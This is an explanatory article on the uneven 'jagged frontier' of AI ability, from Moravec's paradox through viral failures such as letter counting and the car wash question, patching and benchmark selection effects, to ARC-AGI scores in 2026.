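# The jagged frontier: why AI is strong at hard tasks and weak at some easy ones

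## What the jagged frontier is and where the idea came from

The jagged frontier is the uneven boundary between the tasks an AI system does well and those it does badly. A system may do work that few people can do and then fail at something most people manage without thinking, so the boundary does not match how hard people find the tasks. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives an example. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. On ClockBench, a test of reading the time from analog clocks, the best model was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. These are the best results on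 two separate tests, so the contrast describes the field and not necessarily any single system. The clock score also dates from early 2026 at the latest, and models changed a good deal during the rest of that year.

An AI system is jagged when its ability relative to people varies widely from task to task. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call the concept "inherently anthropocentric". Most adults can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, and a machine with the same strengths and weaknesses would count as smooth. A machine that was equally worse than people at everything, or equally better, would also be smooth, and would score zero on the jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues propose. A pocket calculator is extremely jagged because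 it is far better than people at arithmetic and can do almost nothing else.

Jaggedness is therefore different from weakness. A system that improves only at tasks where it was already ahead of people becomes more jagged. Jaggedness also depends on which people the system is compared with, since a chess program that beats nearly every adult may still lose to grandmasters. A capability profile lists a system's scores on different tasks without averaging them. A spike in the profile is an ability far above the others, and the floor is the level the system reaches on every task.

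### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists noticed the pattern decades before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that it was fairly easy to get a computer to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

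Moravec (1991) described the history behind it in *The Universal Robot*. By 1965, programs were proving theorems in logic and geometry, solving calculus problems and playing good checkers. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that only had to reason performed about as well as first-year college students, but the robots did far worse. Even the best took hours to find and pick up a few toy blocks, and they often failed. The gap remained when Moravec wrote. Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but the best robot anyone could build to handle ordinary chess pieces was complex and unreliable.

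Moravec also estimated the size of the gap. He compared the nerve circuits of the retina with robot programs that did similar work, then extrapolated to the whole brain. By his estimate, an average computer in 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. These figures span twelve orders of magnitude, but their exact values are unreliable because they rest on a long extrapolation from one well-understood circuit.

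Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, had run into the same problem himself. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) described how he and Seymour Papert set out in the 1960s to make a robot that could build with children's blocks. They needed programs to find the edges of the blocks, recognize the robot's own hand, confirm by touch what the camera had detected, and check that each step had gone as planned. Even keeping the robot from reusing blocks that were already in the tower turned out to be complicated. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best."

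### The evolutionary explanation

The usual explanation of the paradox is evolution. Natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain now do this work very efficiently. Nobody counts these skills as achievements, because every healthy person and most animals have them and use them without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain does it slowly and with conscious effort. How hard a task feels therefore depends on how well evolution has prepared people for it, and is a poor measure of how much computation it needs. A machine does not share that history, so there is no reason why tasks should have the same order of difficulty for it as for people.

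Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made the argument with a timeline in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). He dated single-celled life to about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish and vertebrates to 550 million and mammals to 250 million. Writing is less than 5,000 years old, and expert knowledge goes back a few hundred years. Brooks inferred that reason and language are "all rather simple" once a creature can move about and sense a changing world. He therefore built his robots in layers that each connected sensing to action. The first, Allen, had a bottom layer that kept it away from obstacles, a second that made it wander and a third that sent it toward distant parts of the room.

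Brooks also considered the objection that symbols might have been the key invention, since evolution sped up once they appeared, and that researchers could therefore skip the slow early part and start with symbols. He replied that mobile robots working from symbols performed worse than robots like his own. That was a fair reply in 1990, but it depended on how well robots performed at the time.

The evolutionary argument is a good reason not to judge how hard a task will be for machines by how hard it is for people, but it does not show that reasoning is easy. People may reason clumsily because the ability evolved recently, and reasoning may also be hard in itself. Moravec further claimed that abstract thought is not very difficult in itself, but he based this on the programs then available, which worked in small worlds with fixed rules.

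Minsky had another explanation, based on the variety of knowledge a task requires rather than its evolutionary age. In *Uncommon Sense*, a later section of the same book, he pointed out that the early expert programs (one for logic in 1956, one for calculus in 1961) each contained no more than a hundred or so facts, most of them similar. A child building a house of blocks uses knowledge of shape, color, space, time, support and balance, and also has to keep track of what it is doing. Expertise requires a lot of knowledge of a few kinds, while common sense requires many kinds, each of which has to be represented in its own way. Both explanations imply that calculus should be easier for a machine than building with blocks, but they differ on other tasks. The thinking involved in planning a wedding should be easy for a machine on Moravec's account, because the activity is recent by evolutionary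 standards, but hard on Minsky's, because it mixes many unrelated kinds of knowledge.

### How the paradox has held up

Sight was long a standard example of Moravec's paradox, but it no longer is. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, dates the change to around 2012 and 2013, when deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) sharply raised the accuracy of object recognition. Most of the scientific ideas behind it already existed in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out, but researchers had not yet run them on graphics processors. Stanford HAI now lists ImageNet, a long-running test of image classification, among those on which the best systems match or exceed people. AI has also become much better at driving, which requires both perception and movement on real streets. By late 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo had roughly 2,500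 driverless cars and was providing about 450,000 trips a week in American cities. Robotaxis so far operate mostly where the weather is good, however, and off-site staff can take over when necessary.

Moravec would not have been surprised that machines learned to see. He thought the main obstacle was computing power, and in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he forecast that cheap machines would have enough of it in the 2020s. The role of graphics processors fits this view rather well. But Moravec's paradox was a poor guide to which ability would come next. Anyone who used it in 2011 to predict that object recognition would be among the last abilities to arrive was wrong within two years. Machines also did not acquire all of perception at once, as the clock scores show.

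Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes the more basic complaint that nobody ever tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate each one's difficulty for people and for machines, and plot the results. AI researchers mostly talk about two corners of that plot. One contains tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing soccer, which make attractive challenges because people prove they are possible. The opposite corner contains tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, such as searching the web, which attract money because they are useful. But a great many tasks are easy for both (tic-tac-toe, judging how bright an image is) or hard for both (predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts). Omitting these makes the remaining points slope downward, whether or not tasks in general follow that pattern.

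This seems right, and it seriously weakens the strong form of the paradox, in which the harder a task is for people, the easier it is for machines. A weaker form holds up better. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) says only that a task's difficulty for people correlates weakly, at best, with its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline each cat in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s. The jagged frontier requires only this weak relation. Still, Narayanan's question about selection applies to the weak form too, because a correlation depends on which tasks are included, and there is no agreed list of all tasks from which to draw a fair sample.

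Narayanan also doubts that "reasoning" is one skill, a view closer to Minsky's than to Moravec's. The old symbolic programs did well in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete, but failed in open ones, where reasoning requires common sense.

### Household robots

The paradox has lasted longest in housework. In 1991 Moravec expected a first generation of general-purpose robots to arrive between about 2000 and 2010, and some of them to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. The success rate people now quote, 12%, comes from simulated robots in simulated homes. Stanford HAI's summary of its 2026 findings nevertheless states that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks", and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim in almost the same words.

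The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge was a contest based on a set of 1,000 simulated activities, which researchers drew up after asking people which chores they wanted robots to help with. According to Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard*, the winning entry fully completed 12.4% of the tasks on the held-out test, and scored about 26% with partial credit for completed sub-goals. The winning team, Robot Learning Collective, reported that results varied widely by task. The team said its system had almost solved some tasks and failed all ten trials of others.

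Stanford HAI contrasts the 12% with a success rate of 89.4% on RLBench, a test of robot manipulation, and attributes the gap to the difference between controlled settings and unpredictable homes. But both tests are simulations, and the length of the tasks looks like a better explanation than the realism of the setting. RLBench's 18 tasks are short, such as picking up an object or stacking items. The BEHAVIOR tasks take minutes, require moving between rooms and involve many objects, so a single mistake can make the whole task fail.

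A second contest, Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026), set 100 full-length tasks and was due to announce its winners on November 4, 2026, so 12.4% is the best score of 2025 and shouldn't be taken as the best at the end of 2026. The organizers also supplied 20,000 recordings, about 1,950 hours, of people steering the simulated robot by remote control. If people can do chores with that robot, its arms and wheels are probably good enough, and the difficulty is mostly in controlling them.

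Robots do better at jobs that stay the same than at varied ones like tidying a stranger's kitchen. Figure 02, a humanoid robot from the company Figure AI, spent 11 months on the line at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 parts.

### The word "jagged"

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in 2023, in a field experiment with management consultants. Morris and colleagues credit them with the idea that, in knowledge work, how hard a task seems to people does not correlate with whether AI can do it. Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania and one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, popularized the phrase through his newsletter. He compared the frontier to an invisible fortress wall that juts out in some places and folds back in others.

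In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, began using "jagged intelligence" to describe how the best models could do very impressive work and still struggle with silly problems. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, uses the term with a slightly different emphasis in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). She finds it odd that a system does excellently on some problems and fails on similar ones. In people, skill at one kind of problem often predicts skill at similar kinds.

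Differing from people in ability and being inconsistent are separate properties, though writers often treat them as one. A calculator's abilities differ enormously from a person's, but it is consistent from one sum to the next. A language model may have both properties.

### Language models and how people test them

Most of the recent argument concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a program built from layers of simple arithmetic units, that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible continuation. In Mitchell's example, the model should give "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one after the words "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". The model works with tokens, which are chunks of text that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, so the model does not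 normally receive a word letter by letter.

In pretraining, the first stage of building such a model, developers feed the network vast amounts of text and have it predict each next token. After each round, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of the connections between its units) so that the correct token becomes more probable. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had about 175 billion weights. More training then turns this predictor into a model people can talk to. For instance, workers compare several answers to the same request, and developers use the workers' preferences to adjust the model again.

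In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program judges the model's answers. The model attempts a problem many times, the program checks whether each sum is correct or each piece of code runs, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a method of this sort to train its R1 model, released in January 2025, comparing groups of answers against rules fixed in advance. The technique suits mathematics and code better than legal argument, where no program can immediately tell whether a brief is good. A reasoning model is a language model trained, often in this way, to work through a problem at length before it answers.

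A benchmark is a fixed test for AI systems, and an item is one question or task in it. GSM8K, for example, consists of more than 8,000 grade-school arithmetic word problems. An item's difficulty is how likely a given group of people or models is to fail it. The human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test, like the 90.1% on ClockBench, and it depends on who took the test and under what conditions. Scores can also mislead when a model has seen the items, or something close to them, during training. This very probably happened with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Mitchell notes that it did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and far worse on later ones.

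Finally, a model usually runs inside a harness, the software that passes it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions, such as running code or clicking a button. Morris and colleagues therefore separate the jaggedness of a model from that of a whole system with its tools and interface, and they compare the model alone with people who also have no tools. Allowing tools can change the result. A language model that makes mistakes when it multiplies ten-digit numbers by itself will get them right if the harness lets it call a calculator. Most people also need a calculator to do this reliably.

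## Reports of simple tasks that strong models fail, and what happens after developers fix them

Many people first encounter the jagged frontier through a single question that a chatbot got wrong. Someone posts the exchange, others try the question on other chatbots, and for a few weeks it becomes an informal test of AI. One report is weak evidence, but researchers have turned several into proper experiments.

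### Letters in berries

The best-known case is the request to "count the number of Rs in strawberry". For a long time, even the largest language models answered two. The usual explanation is that a model receives tokens rather than letters. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) report in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that the most advanced models now answer correctly when asked directly, but that small variations still produced wrong answers from ChatGPT 5, Gemini and Claude 4.5 on November 16, 2025. The variations used misspelled and made-up words, including "strawberry" with an extra r. The researchers needed only a few attempts to get these errors and published a selection of screenshots, so the error rate is unknown. The screenshots also don't show whether current models still fail, because all three companies have released newer ones since then.

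When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Sherwood News collected complaints about its mistakes with the letters in words. The sociologist Kieran Healy posted its wrong answer about the letters in "blueberry" on August 7, and someone who asked which US states have an R in their names got a list that included Indiana and Illinois.

Small models do much worse. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), several open models, including small versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, counted letters with accuracy close to the 33% expected from random guessing.

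Rabe and colleagues also ran a training experiment, which is more informative than their screenshots. They trained two small models from scratch on the same text and gave one of them extra information about how each token is spelled. When asked to complete the sentence "The number of times the letter R occurs in strawberry is", the ordinary model answered 2 and the model with spelling information answered 3. On 2,450 similar questions about other words, however, the model with spelling information was right only 27.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary model, so its correct answer about strawberry did not show that it had learned to count letters.

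### The car wash

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the next case to a social media post of February 15, 2026. The question begins "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away" and ends "Should I walk or drive?" All four chat assistants in the post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

Four days later, Wunderlich published a larger trial for the software company Opper, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. When each model was asked once, 11 of the 53 chose driving. When each was asked ten more times, only five chose driving every time: xAI's Grok-4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Thirty-three never chose it, and GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten.

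Of 10,000 people who answered the same two-button question, 71.5% chose driving. Some of the others probably tapped a button without reading closely, but the result still casts doubt on the assumption that everyone gets this question right.

Most of the wrong answers described walking as quick, cheap and good for the environment. Some right answers came with reasoning that was no better. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, chose driving in the first trial on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the next ten trials it gave the same argument but chose walking every time.

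Models continued to fail the car wash question after it was publicized. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, recorded 22 answers for walking and 12 for driving. In a second Opper poll on the same question, walking got 36 of 49 votes. In July 2026, Li and colleagues tested ten models on 16 similar questions, in which an object has to be at the destination. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout 28%. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. So in mid-2026 some leading models no longer had the problem, or had never had it, while others clearly did.

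### Riddles with one detail changed

Altered riddles are another common source of these reports. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer must ferry a fox, a chicken and some corn over a river in a boat with room for only one of them at a time. Salesforce's *Jagged Intelligence in the Enterprise* changed the puzzle so that the boat holds all three. The farmer then needs only one trip, but two leading reasoning models of the time gave the usual solution with several crossings.

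The answer to the old joke "Where does Christmas come before Thanksgiving?" is "in the dictionary". Salesforce swapped the two holidays, which makes the answer "on the calendar". OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini both got the swapped version wrong. The o3-mini-high setting, which gives the same model more time to reason, got it right after 49 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for the failed attempt.

These errors come from older models, dating from late 2024 and early 2025. A little more reasoning corrected one of the errors, which is a reason to expect later models to do better on similar riddles.

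### What one failure can show

A recorded failure proves that a particular model, set up in a particular way, can fail on a particular input, but it is almost no evidence of how often the model fails. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, as GPT-5 was on the car wash question. If ten people each try it once, the chance that at least one of them sees a failure is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and the people who see a failure are the ones likely to post about it. A few successes are weak evidence too. A model that is right ten times out of ten could still have a true failure rate of about 26%, because a model with that rate would get all ten right about 5% of the time.

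Even in careful work, the way questions are selected has a large effect on failure rates. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, hidden among distracting numbers. They tested each candidate question on a strong model. They kept the question if the model failed and the wording sounded natural, and rewrote it to hide the trap better if the model passed. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of the final items. Wu and colleagues point out that this method exposes weaknesses but does not estimate how often they occur in everyday use.

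Li and colleagues wrote a broader set of questions about unstated requirements without filtering them in this way, and the same models did far better on it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.9% on the broader set and 44.5% on the benchmark of impossible requests, while GPT-5.4 scored 84.0% and 41.2%. Selection doesn't explain the whole gap, since noticing that a request is impossible is a different task from choosing between walking and driving. But either benchmark alone would give readers a very wrong idea of how common these failures are.

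Results also depend on the test setup. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, chose driving in one of Wunderlich's ten trials. Li and colleagues gave it six phrasings of the car wash question, with the distance set at 100 meters. They compared the probabilities of the two answer words directly, without letting the model write out any reasoning, and driving was the more probable answer in all six.

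A single case also doesn't show why the model failed. A model that recommends walking to the car wash may not know that washing a car requires the car, or it may know this and fail to apply it. Wu and colleagues checked for this kind of missing knowledge in four models. They took the cases where a model had noticed the trap but gone along with the request anyway, and asked about the relevant fact outside the task. The models answered correctly more than 90% of the time, which suggests that, in those cases at least, they had the knowledge and did not apply it.

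### How a famous failure gets patched

Once a model's failure on a question becomes famous, the question is no longer a reliable test. People discuss it online along with the right answer, and their discussion ends up in the next round of pretraining data. Developers may also write training examples about the question, or otherwise try to fix an embarrassing failure before the next release. A later model's correct answer may then reflect the ability, memorization, or both.

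Rabe and colleagues believe developers explicitly trained recent models on the strawberry question, and they present chatbot screenshots from January 2026 as evidence. Their suspicion is plausible, but screenshots of a model's output can't establish what its training data contained. A model might also spell one berry correctly and not another without such training, because it processes text as tokens and has to learn the spelling of each one more or less separately.

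Developers can fix a failure by changing a product's instructions, without retraining the model. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the car wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 20 times with each set of instructions. With no instructions, the model was never right. A template that made it write out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised the score to 85%. Adding facts about the user and the car raised it to 95%, and only combining all the layers Jo tried raised it to 100%. But longer prompts weakened the fix. In a follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the template alone produced 100 correct answers out of 100. Inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, it produced 0 out of 20 with one and 6 out of 20 with the other.

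### The kiwi problem

One way to look for a patch is to change details that shouldn't matter and compare scores on the original and altered versions. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), which describes a contest built around olympiad-style mathematics, lists the usual changes: reword the problem, rename its variables or characters, move the same mathematics into a different story, insert irrelevant information, or add typing errors. A model that has learned the method should score about the same on both versions.

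The best-known study of this kind is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025), which turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into templates for generating many versions of each. According to Apple's summary, every model scored lower when only the numbers changed, and scores fell further as problems gained more clauses. Adding one clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer cut performance by up to 65%. The paper first appeared in October 2024, so the results are for models of that year.

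Melanie Mitchell reproduces one of the altered problems in The Yale Review. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average." The question is how many kiwis he has. The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190. A solver that uses every number in its calculation will subtract the 5 and get 185.

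Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models cannot reason logically and instead replicate steps from their training data. The drop fits that hypothesis, but also others. Nearly every number in a schoolbook word problem is meant to be used, so a model could also subtract five because it guesses wrongly about what the question's author wanted. The extra clause also makes the problem longer and adds a number, and either change might lower accuracy somewhat, whatever the clause means.

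*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (September 2026) can separate these explanations because it pairs each misleading clause with a filler clause of the same length that contains the same number but invites no calculation. In Oliver's case, the filler might be that he finished picking at 5 o'clock. If a model fails only with the clause about small kiwis, the cause is how it interprets that clause. If it also fails with the filler, any stray number is enough to cause the failure. Another version of the filler leaves out the number, which isolates the effect of length.

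### The same test on newer models

The large effect of irrelevant clauses seems to have mostly disappeared in stronger models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (August 2026) reused the same 100 problems and tested seven families of changes, each at several strengths. The earlier studies had mostly used one kind of change at one strength. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when irrelevant context was added.

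Li and colleagues found a similar result for everyday questions. As a control, they added an irrelevant clause to each of their 100 scenarios, such as a couch having a light gray cover. In July 2026, this changed accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points across ten models. Their clauses were not designed to lead a model to do a calculation, so they are a milder test than the clause about small kiwis.

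Harsher changes still sharply reduce some models' accuracy. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (April 2026) applied 13 changes to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Many scramble the text or its layout. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Open models also lost a good deal of accuracy, and some, including versions of Qwen3, dropped to zero on certain kinds of scrambling. All the models did fairly well when the changes affected only words and meanings. A large loss on scrambled text is a limitation, but it is not good evidence that a model memorized the original problems, because people would also find scrambled problems harder.

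### A fixed question or a fixed ability

These results support the more generous view that, after a failure becomes public, developers mostly improve models' general reasoning, which fixes the famous question along with thousands of similar ones that nobody posted. Salesforce found that when reasoning models arrived, the best score on its set of 225 easy questions rose by about 30%. Developers could not have trained on the set as a whole because Salesforce had only just written it, although some of the riddles were variations on familiar ones.

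In the car wash case, Wunderlich's results came out four days after the original post, which is hardly enough time to retrain a model. The five models that were right every time therefore almost certainly hadn't learned the answer from the publicity. Success by models trained after February 2026 can't support the same conclusion.

But even an untrained success can be misleading. A model may choose driving because the car has to be there, or because it tends to choose driving for any question of this sort. Li and colleagues separated these explanations by writing pairs of questions in which an unstated requirement applies to one version and a small edit removes it from the other. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for instance, can walk. Another pair replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. Selectivity is the rate at which a model makes the required choice when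 the requirement applies, minus the rate at which it makes the same choice when the requirement is gone. A model that always chooses driving scores 1 − 1 = 0, even though it answers the viral question correctly every time.

| July 2026 | Respects the requirement when it applies | Makes the same choice when it is gone | Selectivity (before rounding) | Right on car wash type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
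| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – |

The human scores are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues used the same people's ratings to decide which questions to keep. Even so, the best models come close to them. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, which is all a conventional test would have recorded, but in 18% of trials it acted on one that didn't apply.

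The pairs are also a stricter test of prompts meant to fix the problem. Wu and colleagues found that a short instruction to check feasibility first greatly improved scores on their impossible requests. But every one of those requests contained a trap, so an instruction that made a model suspicious of every request would have looked just as good. When Li and colleagues tried three kinds of instruction on four models, only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, and that gain was small. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions raised its score by nine points on their earlier, unpaired benchmark but slightly lowered its selectivity on the pairs.

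Pooled over the ten models, the rate of needless caution was 19% for questions of the car wash type and between 21% and 28% for the other types. If developers had patched the car wash question by teaching models to answer "drive", the needless caution should be concentrated in questions of that type. The results therefore count against such a crude patch, although they can't rule one out for an individual model. They don't show a general fix either. Five months after the question went viral, models respected the requirement in 73% of trials on car wash questions, compared with 92% or more on every other type.

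A more direct test would compare the same developer's models from before and after a failure becomes public, using similar questions that researchers had kept private. If the later model improves only on the famous question, the fix was a patch. If it improves about equally on the famous and private questions, and its selectivity also rises, the training fixed the whole class of failures. Developers could run a cleaner test by training two copies of a model, one with the publicized question and its discussion in the data and one without, and then giving both copies the private questions.

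## Benchmarks built from tasks that people find easy

A famous question makes a poor test once its answer is public, so several research groups have built benchmarks from many tasks that people find easy. They choose tasks that require no special training, have ordinary people try them, and drop the ones that too few people can solve. They keep most of the remaining tasks secret so that developers can't train models on them.

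GAIA, a set of 466 questions for AI assistants, was an early example from 2023. Its questions take several steps and often web searches to answer, but no expertise. People got 92% right, while GPT-4 with plug-ins got 15%. The ARC-AGI series began in 2019 and is now in its third version, so it gives a better idea of what happens to such a test over time.

### Grid puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed ARC-AGI-1 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the first grids might show green outlines, some closed and some with a gap, and the second grids would look the same except that yellow fills the closed outlines. The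 puzzles rely on ideas that the designers expect everyone to have, such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside, and not on words or facts about the world.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format.

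Computers made slow progress at first. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the secret puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power.

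ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, after testing puzzles on more than 400 people (ARC Prize, 2025). The test sets include only puzzles that at least two people solved within two attempts, and models also get two attempts. People can therefore solve every puzzle, but the puzzles are not very easy, since the average tester solved only 60%. At the launch, ordinary language models scored 0% and an early version of o3 scored an estimated 4%. The best entry in the 2025 contest reached 24%. According to ARC Prize's table of results, GPT-5.6 was at 92.5% by July 2026, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November.

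Some of this rise may reflect practice. ARC Prize believes that developers, by accident or on purpose, trained their models on so many similar puzzles that the secret ones were no longer really new. A model can even produce the practice material itself, by inventing puzzles, solving them, checking the answers and training on the reasoning that worked. As evidence, ARC Prize cites a transcript in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". That is ARC's own color code, but the prompt had given neither the code nor the name of the test. The transcript shows that the model knew the format, but not how much it had practiced, since the public puzzles have been online for years.

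### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough that random moves occasionally finish it, and later levels combine what the player has discovered.

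Ten members of the public tried each game at a test center in San Francisco. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. A game qualified if at least two of the ten finished every level the first time they saw it. That is a low bar for calling a game easy, because a game that each tester had only a 20% chance of finishing would still qualify 62% of the time. However, six or more people finished many of the games. ARC Prize keeps 110 of the 135 games private and has published the other 25, which are easier, as a demonstration.

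The score depends on how few actions a model needs. For each level, ARC Prize sets the human baseline at the median number of actions among testers who finished it. If the baseline is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)². With a baseline of 10 actions, a model that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. In this example, ARC Prize would stop the attempt at 50 actions to save money. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer between them doesn't lower the score.

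Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game with five levels, the first makes up 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that plays the first three levels as efficiently as the baseline player and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Beating the baseline on one level earns a little extra credit, but never enough to make up for a level the model didn't finish. The overall score is the average across games.

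A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is well above what an average person would get. The human baseline for each level leaves out testers who failed to finish it, whereas a model that fails scores zero. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC's records of play that the average human tester would score about 48%. OpenAI had an interest in reporting a low figure, but the scoring rule makes one plausible.

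### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8% on July 9, 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on July 24. On September 3, ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that the new model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another called the Provider Adapter.

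The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the conversation when it gets long. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

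*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports both kinds of score for some newer models, based on the results the foundation released on December 4.

| ARC-AGI-3, private games | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
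| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's table doesn't list the harness used for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was presumably the adapter, because the model scored much lower with the standard harness. The choice of harness also changes the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness and behind it with the adapter.

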